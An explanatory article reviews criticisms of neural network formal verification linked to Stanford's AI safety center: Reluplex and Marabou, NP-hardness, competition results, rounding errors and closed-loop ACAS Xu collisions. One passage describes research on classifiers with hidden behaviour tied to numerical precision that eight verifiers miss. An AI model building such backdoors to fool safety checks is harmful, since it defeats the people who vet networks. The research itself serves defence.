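# Criticisms of the Stanford Center for AI Safety's Formal Verification of Neural Networks

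## What exact verification proves and how Stanford's tools do it

Neural network verification uses computers to prove mathematical facts about how a trained neural network behaves. Given enough time, exact verification either proves that a property holds for all inputs in a region or finds an input that violates it. Until 2017, exact tools could handle only very small networks, some with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that proved properties of networks with 300 neurons.

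*Reluplex* has five authors, all of whom worked at Stanford University. Three have ties to the Stanford Center for AI Safety, whose stated mission is to ensure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and beneficial for humanity". *Timeline of AI safety* dates the center's launch to 2018, shortly after the algorithm appeared. According to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), its co-directors are Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, who both co-wrote *Reluplex*, and Grace Gao, who works on navigation and the safety of autonomous systems. David Dill, who also co-wrote *Reluplex*, is an affiliated faculty member. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges the center's funding for the tool it describes, a later version of Reluplex's successor. The center now also researches governance, human oversight and the safety of large language models, so objections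 to exact verification apply to only part of its work.

Critics mainly object that exact verification takes too much computing time on large networks, that the properties it proves are too narrow to establish that a system is safe, and that the method does not carry over to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Most of these critics discuss the method, or formal verification in general, and do not name the center.

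### What a proof covers

The neural networks that Reluplex handles are formulas that pass a list of numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). The ReLU is active when z is positive, passing z on unchanged, and inactive when z is negative, outputting 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so the whole network is piecewise linear, which means its graph is made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

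The usual way to check such a network is to run it on many inputs and look at the results. This can find errors, but it cannot show that there are none, because a region of real numbers has infinitely many points and a network can misbehave between any two that a tester tries. Three neurons are enough to do it. Take a network with one input x and the output

2000 · [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5005) + ReLU(x − 0.501)].

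Testing the network at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 gives an output of 0 all 1,001 times, but at x = 0.5005 the output is 1. A finer grid would catch this spike but could still miss a narrower one.

Verification starts from a specification, a mathematical statement of the property to be proved. It normally gives a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet there. The verifier searches for a violation, using a query made up of the network, the constraints on the inputs, and constraints on the outputs that describe the property failing. If the specification is that the output stays below 10 for every input between 0 and 1, the query asks for an input between 0 and 1 whose output is at least 10. The verifier answers SAT (satisfiable) and returns such an input if one exists, or answers UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none exists and the property therefore holds.

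A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every query when given enough time. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a tool that answered "don't know" to every query would be sound. Exact verification is meant to be both sound and complete.

The property that researchers check most often on image classifiers and similar networks is local robustness. Small changes to an input, too small for a person to care about, can make a network change its answer. A network is locally robust at a chosen input x, for a distance δ, if

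label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ,

where the label is the network's answer and ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single input number. For a picture, this means that nobody can change the label by altering each pixel by at most δ. The query asks for an x′ inside this box at which some other label does at least as well, and in practice there is one such query for each rival label. A proof of this kind is about one x. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

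### How Reluplex searches

The name Reluplex stands for "ReLU with Simplex". Simplex is a standard, decades-old algorithm for solving systems of linear equations whose variables have lower and upper bounds. It begins with a trial value for every variable. Whenever a variable is out of bounds, simplex moves it back in and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. It stops when every variable is within bounds, or when one is out of bounds and the others can't be adjusted within their own bounds to bring it back. In the second case the system has no solution.

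Simplex can handle a network's weights and constants, which are linear, but it can't handle a ReLU. A case split replaces the problem with two subproblems, one in which the ReLU is active (z at least 0) and one in which it is inactive (z at most 0). In each subproblem, that ReLU is a linear equation. Splitting n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ subproblems, so Reluplex puts off splitting for as long as it can.

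It does this by turning each ReLU into a pair of variables, b for the value going in and f for the value coming out. The two ought to satisfy f = max(0, b), but Reluplex lets a pair break this rule for a while, just as simplex lets a variable stray out of bounds. The search then runs as follows:

1. If a variable is out of bounds, fix it with simplex steps.
2. If all variables are within bounds but some ReLU pair is broken, repair the pair by changing b or f. The repair may push other variables out of bounds, and then the search returns to step 1.
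3. If the same pair has needed five repairs, make a case split on it and search the two subproblems one after the other.
4. If nothing is out of bounds and no pair is broken, answer SAT. The current values describe a real run of the network that violates the property.

When a subproblem has no solution, the search backs up to a case it has not tried. If no such case is left, the answer is UNSAT. Katz and colleagues chose the threshold of five because they found that it worked well.

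The worked example in the Reluplex paper is a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The query asks whether an x in [0, 1] can give a y in [0.5, 1]. Each hidden neuron has an input bᵢ and an output fᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ), and the network's equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. Reluplex tracks the mismatch in each equation as an extra variable that must be 0, so it treats a failed equation as a variable out of bounds. Every variable starts at 0.

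| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | the first ReLU pair is broken |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

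The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5, and the search got there without a single case split. (The paper says that this network's output always equals its input. That is a slip. The network computes |x|, so the two agree only when x is at least 0. The query stays within that range, and its answer is right.)

If the query is instead whether some x in [0, 1] can give a y of at least 1.5, the result is UNSAT, again with no split. Since x is never negative, the first ReLU is always active and the second always outputs 0, so y equals x and can't exceed 1. Reluplex reasons this way throughout the search, using the bounds it has to derive tighter ones, and it never has to split on a ReLU whose state the bounds determine. If the input range is widened to [−1, 1], the bounds alone aren't enough. They show only that each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, which would allow y to reach 2. One case split is enough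 to prove UNSAT, because y = x if b₁ is at least 0 and y = −x if b₁ is at most 0, and neither can exceed 1. A proof about a real network has the same form, with far more cases. On the networks that Katz and colleagues studied, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the state of the rest.

The procedure is complete because at worst it splits on every ReLU, which leaves a finite number of linear problems that simplex can decide. Katz and colleagues prove that it is also sound. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, but their program used floating-point numbers, which round off, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots (the simplex steps that rewrite the equations) and restored the equations from the original ones if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz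 and colleagues acknowledge that this raises confidence in the answers but does not guarantee soundness. Marabou 2.0 can partly close this gap by attaching to an UNSAT answer a certificate that a separate program can check.

### The aircraft networks

The networks that Reluplex is best known for verifying come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed the right advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As an early prototype of a replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together fit in less than 3 MB.

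Each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn, and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

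Developers of an earlier version had tested their system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. For Katz and colleagues that was not enough to rule out faults in a continuous network, for the reason that the spike illustrates, and they wrote ten properties to prove instead. The third says in words that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" will not have the lowest score. As a query it asks for an input with

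- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians
- intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own, of at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly head-on)
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second, and intruder's speed of at least 960
- a score for "clear of conflict" no higher than any of the other four scores.

Reluplex returned UNSAT for all 42 networks checked, so none of them gives "clear of conflict" as its best advice for any input in that region. No amount of testing could have proved this.

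The region is small, though. At these speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart will meet in less than a second. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder at −3.10 radians is as close to head-on as one at 3.10, but the proof does not cover it because it falls outside the constraints.

SAT answers were informative too. One property required that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network either repeat that advisory or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where it did neither. This confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had also found, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder was far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the behavior acceptable because the networks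 are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample proves that a network violates its specification, but a person still has to decide which of the two is wrong.

They also tested local robustness on one of the networks, at five arbitrary inputs and five values of δ. At one input the network was robust for δ = 0.025 but not for 0.05, while at another it was robust for 0.1, the largest value they tried. Some of these proofs took seconds and others took hours.

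Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began in 2019 as a from-scratch re-implementation of the same procedure. Wu and colleagues have since replaced its core repair steps with a faster method but kept the case splits.

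## Why exact verification is expensive and what abstraction changes

Reluplex delays case splits but can't always avoid them, and n undecided ReLUs can mean 2ⁿ subproblems. Every exact verifier faces this problem, not only Stanford's. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, observe that no known algorithm for exact verification scales to the large networks people typically use. Katz and colleagues expected this, since they argued in their 2017 paper that exact verification is NP-complete.

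### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. One can prove a problem is NP-hard by rewriting a known NP-hard problem as a case of it. Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, each made of three terms joined by "or".

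A small network can compute a clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃)).

If x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, all three terms are false and their sum is 0, so y = 1 − max(0, 1) = 0. If x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0, two terms are true and the sum is 2, so y = 1 − max(0, −1) = 1. The ReLU keeps y at 1 whenever at least one term is true. A last neuron adds up the outputs of all m clauses, and the total is m exactly when every clause holds. The network can therefore output m exactly when the formula can be true.

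This works only if every input is 0 or 1. A query can require an input to lie between 0 and 1, but linear constraints that allow both ends also allow everything in between. So for each variable, Katz and colleagues added a gadget (a small piece of network) that computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that only inputs close to 0 or 1 would pass. But at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so 0.5 passes too, and Sälzer and Lange note that every x between 0 and 1 does. This breaks the proof. If every variable is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and each clause outputs 1, so the query is SAT even for a formula that can never be true.

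The repair that Sälzer and Lange published amounts to requiring

ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x) = 1/2.

The left side is the distance from x to 1/2, so only 0 and 1 satisfy the constraint. They add that a later version of the Reluplex paper fixes the gadget differently.

Sälzer and Lange also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, showing that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed checking a solution by running the network on the violating input. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that a short enough list of digits would always suffice. Sälzer and Lange instead use the state of every ReLU, active or inactive, as the proposed solution. Fixing those states leaves only linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, since the whole problem takes only polynomial time when that number is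 bounded.

Sälzer and Lange prove that exact verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so the hardness does not depend on having many layers. They prove the same for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

NP-hardness concerns worst cases. Unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is still an open question (P versus NP), no verifier can settle every query in polynomial time, though many queries could still be easy. NP-hardness also doesn't show that the worst cases take exponential time. Researchers based that claim on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist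 Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis therefore no longer supports the claim that exact verification must take exponential time in the worst case, but exact verification is still NP-hard because the NP-hardness proof never used it.

The refutation doesn't provide a fast verifier, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be much slower than polynomial time. The proof above also only turns formulas into networks, while a verifier would have to turn a network into a formula. This is possible in principle, but the formula has to spell out the network's arithmetic digit by digit, and it can grow so large that the speedup disappears.

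### What the aircraft networks cost

The 2017 experiments on the ACAS Xu networks give an idea of how long exact verification takes. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, which took 394,517 seconds in all (about four and a half days) and 1.5 million case splits, and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7, which requires that one network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. By contrast, property 3, which covers an intruder straight ahead, took about 11 minutes per network.

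All of these networks have 300 ReLUs, so the differences can't come from network size. Verification can take much longer over a larger input region, because more ReLUs can be in either state. At one of the five inputs where Katz and colleagues tested local robustness, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 4 hours for δ = 0.1. Global robustness is harder to verify because the second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs and the inputs aren't confined to a small region.

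Katz and colleagues accept that the worst case is bad but argue that typical queries are much easier, as is often true for solvers of logical formulas. Their results support this. With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, a number with 91 digits, but the proofs of property 1 took about 37,000 splits per network. They also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three of them within a second or so and timed out on the rest. From its logs, they found that the three it solved were the ones it could handle without case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

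This reply is only partly convincing, though, because the tool failed on four of the 45 networks it checked for Property 1, even though all 45 have the same size and design.

### Replacing cases with bounds

Much of the progress since then has come from abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler object that contains all of its behaviors and perhaps others. If the simpler object never violates the property, neither does the network. The usual form is bound propagation, which computes upper and lower bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer.

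The network from the worked example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows why the kind of bound matters. With x between −1 and 1, plain intervals allow y to reach 2, because they treat the two ReLUs as if they were independent, although x can't be 1 and −1 at once. A linear bound keeps track of the connection. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Using this for both ReLUs gives

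y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and 1 is the exact maximum. Proving this by cases takes a split, but the linear bound does it without one.

If z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be any line λz with λ between 0 and 1. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how the CROWN method combines these lines, working backwards from the output, to bound the output in terms of the original inputs. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts λ separately for each neuron to make the bounds as tight as it can.

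Sometimes they still aren't tight enough. Take the network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

again with x between −1 and 1. Its largest output is 0.5. The upper line for the first ReLU is (x + 1)/2, and the best lower line for the other one has λ = 0.5, so the bound is

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.75.

This proves that y stays below 0.8. It can't prove that y stays below 0.7, although that is also true, so the verifier returns "unknown". It would also return "unknown" for the false specification that y stays below 0.4. Bound propagation by itself is therefore sound but not complete.

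Branch and bound makes verification complete again. When the bounds don't settle a query, the verifier splits it and computes new bounds for each part. In the example, splitting on the first ReLU is enough. If x is at least 0, that ReLU outputs x, and the lower line with λ = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. If x is at most 0, both ReLUs output 0. Either way, y is below 0.7. In the worst case the verifier still has to split on every ReLU, so abstraction doesn't avoid NP-hardness, but it can settle many branches early. β-CROWN builds the splits into the bound calculation, which lets a GPU handle thousands of subproblems at the same time.

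In counterexample-guided refinement, the verifier instead searches the abstraction for a violation and, if it finds one, runs the real network on that input. In the example above, the linear bounds allow an output of 0.75 at x = 0.5, which would violate "y stays below 0.7". The real network outputs 0.5 there, so the violation is spurious. The verifier then tightens the abstraction enough to rule it out and searches again. The answer is SAT if the real network violates the property and UNSAT if the abstraction has no violations left.

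### How Marabou changed

Marabou 2.0, by Wu and colleagues, combines case splits with bounds in this way. Between splits, Reluplex repairs one broken ReLU pair at a time, whereas Marabou 2.0 by default uses a procedure called DeepSoI (SoI stands for "sum of infeasibilities"). DeepSoI adds up how far all the pairs are from obeying the ReLU rule and tries to reduce the total to 0. If it succeeds, it has found a real run of the network that violates the property. When Marabou needs to split, it picks the ReLU that affects this total most. Each time the search reaches a new state, the tool runs bound propagation and passes the tighter bounds to the search, so fewer ReLUs need a split. It also has a mode that uses counterexample-guided refinement for sigmoid and tanh, smooth activation functions that no finite number of case splits can make linear.

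A better data structure in Marabou 2.0 made one pass of bound propagation, which runs before the search begins, about 60 times faster. The earlier version handled a split by adding new equations. Marabou 2.0 changes a variable's bounds instead, which cut the time spent on simplex by more than half. These gains are for single components, so a whole query speeds up by less than 60 times.

A verifier can also save work by learning from failed branches of its search. Reluplex did this in a simple form. When it reached a contradiction, it could identify which earlier split had caused it and undo everything after that split. Full conflict learning also records the combination of ReLU states that failed, so that the search never tries it again. Wu and colleagues were still working towards full conflict learning in 2024. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, is built around it.

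### What current tools can settle

Verifiers compete every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Marabou 2.0 came second in 2023 and was the best of the tools that ran without a GPU. It was not among the seven tools ranked in 2025, so the 2025 results don't show how it compares with the current leaders. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines the CROWN methods with branch and bound, came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The organizers note that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU-based linear bounds with branch and bound.

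The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million. The winner's results on six of the 25 benchmarks show that size is a poor predictor of difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Relusplitter (rewritten networks) | 13,000 to 625,000 | 220 | 171 |
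| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 129 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The competition counts timeouts, errors and "unknown" answers together as unsolved, so the 71 open queries on CIFAR-100 were not necessarily all timeouts.

Verification of ACAS Xu has clearly improved since 2017, partly because of better hardware. Three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, including property 7 and the four cases of property 1 on which Reluplex had timed out.

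The result on VGGNet16, the largest network, is less impressive than it looks. There were only 18 queries, which allowed anywhere from one pixel to all of them to change. When only a few pixels can change, the state of most ReLUs is already determined. The CIFAR-100 networks are around forty times smaller, yet the winning tool left more than a third of the 200 queries unresolved. Those queries were harder than average because the benchmark's designers had removed any that plain CROWN could prove, and the time limit was 100 seconds. Another tool, NNV, reported proofs for 190 queries, but 19 of those counted as wrong when the organizers rescored the results with a small allowance for rounding.

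Relusplitter directly tests the role of undecided ReLUs, those whose state the bounds can't determine, by rewriting a network so that it has more of them but computes the same function. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, none with more than 625,000 parameters, and the winner left 49 of the 220 queries unresolved.

The SAT ReLU benchmark comes from the hardness proof. Its designer generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which can be true, and turned them into networks with gadgets inspired by those in the Reluplex paper. Three tools gave correct answers for all 100, while the other four each settled between 10 and 59 of them. These results don't contradict NP-hardness, because the formulas have at most 100 variables and ordinary logic solvers easily handle random formulas of that size.

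The tools may have improved since. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, scheduled the next set of results for July 2026.

Memory also limits verification, because in standard bound-propagation programs a single GPU has to hold both the network's weights and the matrices that describe the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried splitting this data across two GPUs with techniques used to train large models. One technique, which divides both the weights and the bound matrices, cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB on a very wide network with one hidden layer. On deeper networks the bounds became looser, because the program fell back on plain intervals in places, and for one six-layer network they were off by as much as 792. Bounds that loose are still sound, but they will rarely prove anything.

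Their other technique divides only the weights across GPUs and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. It saved no memory with branch and bound, where most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN. These slopes took up about 1.5 GB for a network whose weights needed 1.5 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes next, which would make room for larger networks but would not reduce the number of case splits.

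## What a proof about a network leaves out of a system's safety

Even if verifiers could settle every query in seconds, an UNSAT answer would only prove that a network, taken as a formula over the real numbers, meets one specification. The safety of an aircraft that uses the network also depends on whether the specification captures what matters, whether the onboard computer calculates the same values as the formula, and how the aircraft responds to a long series of outputs. Stanford researchers have worked on all of these problems and raised some of the objections themselves.

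### Specifying what a camera sees

If a network is proved locally robust at 1,000 photographs, the proofs cover only 1,000 small boxes around them, and the next photograph will almost certainly fall outside every box. A photograph of the same scene in different light will almost certainly fall outside too, because most of its pixels change by more than δ. Local robustness also requires only that the network give nearby images the same label as the original, so a network can be provably robust at an image it mislabels.

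A more useful property would be that the aircraft stays on the runway whenever the camera shows one. But proving this requires a formula that describes all images of a runway in terms of pixels, and nobody can write one. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues make this objection to their own field in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). (Sydney Katz is not the Katz who led Reluplex, but Kochenderfer co-wrote both papers.) They note that verification researchers had therefore mostly studied robustness to noise, which leaves out changes in lighting or the presence of skid marks.

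They used a second neural network in place of the missing formula. The controller they wanted to verify steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 meters per second. It takes an image from a camera on the wing, reduced to 8 × 16 gray pixels, and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centerline and its heading error θ. The steering angle is then −0.74p − 0.44θ. Using 10,000 images from a flight simulator, they trained a generator, a network that produces a runway image for any given p and θ. The generator also takes two numbers that stand for whatever else varies, such as whether a dash of the centerline is in view. Feeding its output into the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, and a person can easily write down the ranges of those four.

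They divided the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier that combines bound propagation with splitting found the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network could command. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might be in one step later. By chaining these steps, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft is near the center within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards.

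All of this holds only for images that the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, the researchers computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. In the worst case, the nearest image had the runway's edge line at a slightly different angle. They rejected another generator because it missed large parts of the centerline. For the generator they kept, the distances still aren't zero, so strictly speaking the proof doesn't cover even the training images. The training images also come from a single 200-meter stretch of one simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. The generator makes it possible to state the property, but researchers can only measure, not prove, whether the generator matches the real world.

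### Rounding on the deployed computer

Verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 when added from left to right, because the computer can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the sum comes to 1. Different processors and software libraries add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs from the same input on different machines.

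Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They tested MIPVerify, an exact verifier, on two small image classifiers. They adjusted the brightness of images until MIPVerify only just declared the network robust, then searched the region it had declared safe for an image that the network would label differently when run. They found one in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images and five ways of running the networks. The CROWN verifier has looser bounds, which leave a margin for such error. It could not prove robustness at any of the adjusted images, so it made no false claims there. They could get a false claim from CROWN only with a network they had built for the purpose.

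These failures occur at the edge of what the verifier can prove. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker can make the difference arbitrarily large. They built image classifiers with hidden behavior that depends on the numerical precision or the order of operations. One such network was 98.11 percent accurate in one computing environment and 0.11 percent accurate in another. They tried eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN, and each missed the hidden behavior in at least two of the five networks. They did not test Marabou. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the network's mathematical formula has the property and only the deployed network lacks it.

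This attack requires control over the network's weights, so it mainly matters to someone who relies on verification to vet a network from an untrusted source. A developer checking their own network has more reason to worry about the kind of error Jia and Rinard found. In both cases, the solution is to verify the computation that will run in deployment. Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if its precision, rounding and order of operations are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly. They know of no method that is sound when the order varies from run to run.

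A related problem is that the verifier itself can make mistakes. To address this, *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced certificates that Marabou can attach to its UNSAT answers. Each certificate is a tree that follows the case splits, and each branch ends with a list of multipliers for combining the equations into a contradiction.

The earlier query was whether y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can reach 1.5 for some x between −1 and 1. In the branch where the first ReLU is active, x is at least 0, so the second ReLU outputs f₂ = 0. Adding the equations y = f₁ + f₂, f₁ = b₁ and b₁ = x, each with a multiplier of 1, gives y = x + f₂. The right side is at most 1, but y has to be at least 1.5, so this branch is impossible. A similar sum rules out the other branch. The checker only has to redo these additions and confirm that the tree covers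 every case, which is much simpler than searching for the proof.

Isac and colleagues ran 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them and produced a certificate for each; only UNSAT answers need certificates. The checker fully confirmed 97. In the other 16, it rejected 77 branches out of 1.46 million, and a slower but more precise solver then confirmed Marabou's conclusion on all 77. Producing the certificates added 5.7 percent to the running time on average. The certificates did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search starts.

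Later work has made the checking more reliable. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker that uses exact arithmetic and has a core proved correct by computer. Certificates are still practical only for some networks. The experiments in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) use six sets of benchmarks, including every competition benchmark that the certificate-producing version of Marabou can reasonably handle. Even when carefully checked, a certificate confirms only the solver's reasoning about the formula and doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

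### Verifying the network and the aircraft together

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one advisory at a time. Property 3, which covers an intruder straight ahead, doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss the intruder. Whether it misses depends on how the aircraft turns and on the advice it gets over the next minute or two. Bak and Tran (2022) make this criticism of most research on these networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, using property 3 as their example.

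Bak and Tran set out to prove that the whole system avoids collisions. They assumed, in the system's favor, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They counted it as a collision if the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other horizontally when they lost vertical separation. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left finitely many inputs, so they could run the networks on each one. They then worked backwards from the collisions, one second at a time, to see whether any could follow from a state in which the aircraft were still out of range.

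The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also happened when Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding. In one case, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of a faster intruder approaching from behind, but the networks turn it back into that path. In another, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

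So networks with verified properties can still steer an aircraft into a collision in these encounters, which the proofs didn't cover. The favorable assumptions make the result stronger, since failures with perfect sensors can't be due to sensor error. The result applies to the early prototype, though, and not to every version of ACAS Xu.

Bak and Tran also used the same method to prove, in about 32 minutes, that the system with rounding is safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They found a collision in the original system at a speed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. They suggest keeping the rounding step in the deployed system so that the proof would apply to it directly. That system would then behave like a large lookup table, which the networks were meant to replace.

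Most closed-loop tools work forwards instead. They compute the reachable set, meaning all the states that the system can be in at a given time, and check that it never touches an unsafe state. An exact reachable set is usually too expensive, so the tools compute a larger set that contains it, and the excess can build up from step to step. Suppose that the state changes by the rule

x′ = x − 0.5 · N(x),

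where the network computes N(x) = x, and that x starts between 0.9 and 1.1. Each step really just halves x. But a tool that computes a range for x and a range for N(x) separately loses the fact that they are equal. It has to allow for the largest x together with the smallest N(x), which gives 1.1 − 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.65, and for the reverse, which gives 0.9 − 0.5 · 1.1 = 0.35.

| Step | True range | True width | Range from separate intervals | Width |
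|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.225 to 0.275 | 0.05 | 0.025 to 0.475 | 0.45 |

After ten steps, the computed range is more than 11 wide, while the true range is about 0.0002 wide. The system settles, but the tool can't prove it. Better tools keep track of how the network's output depends on the state, as linear bounds do within a network, or split the starting set into smaller pieces.

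The annual ARCH-COMP competition shows what such tools can do. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the 2026 competition included four tools and 12 benchmarks. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers.

| Benchmark | Controller | Property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | all four tools proved it |
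| Quadrotor | 3 hidden layers of 64 | settles at a target altitude within 5 seconds | two tools proved it, one could not |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft) | 9 networks with 5 hidden layers of 20 | stays out of the near-collision zone for 10 seconds | three tools proved it for some initial climb rates and found violations for others |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 hidden layers of 256 | obeys a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | two tools tried, neither could settle it |

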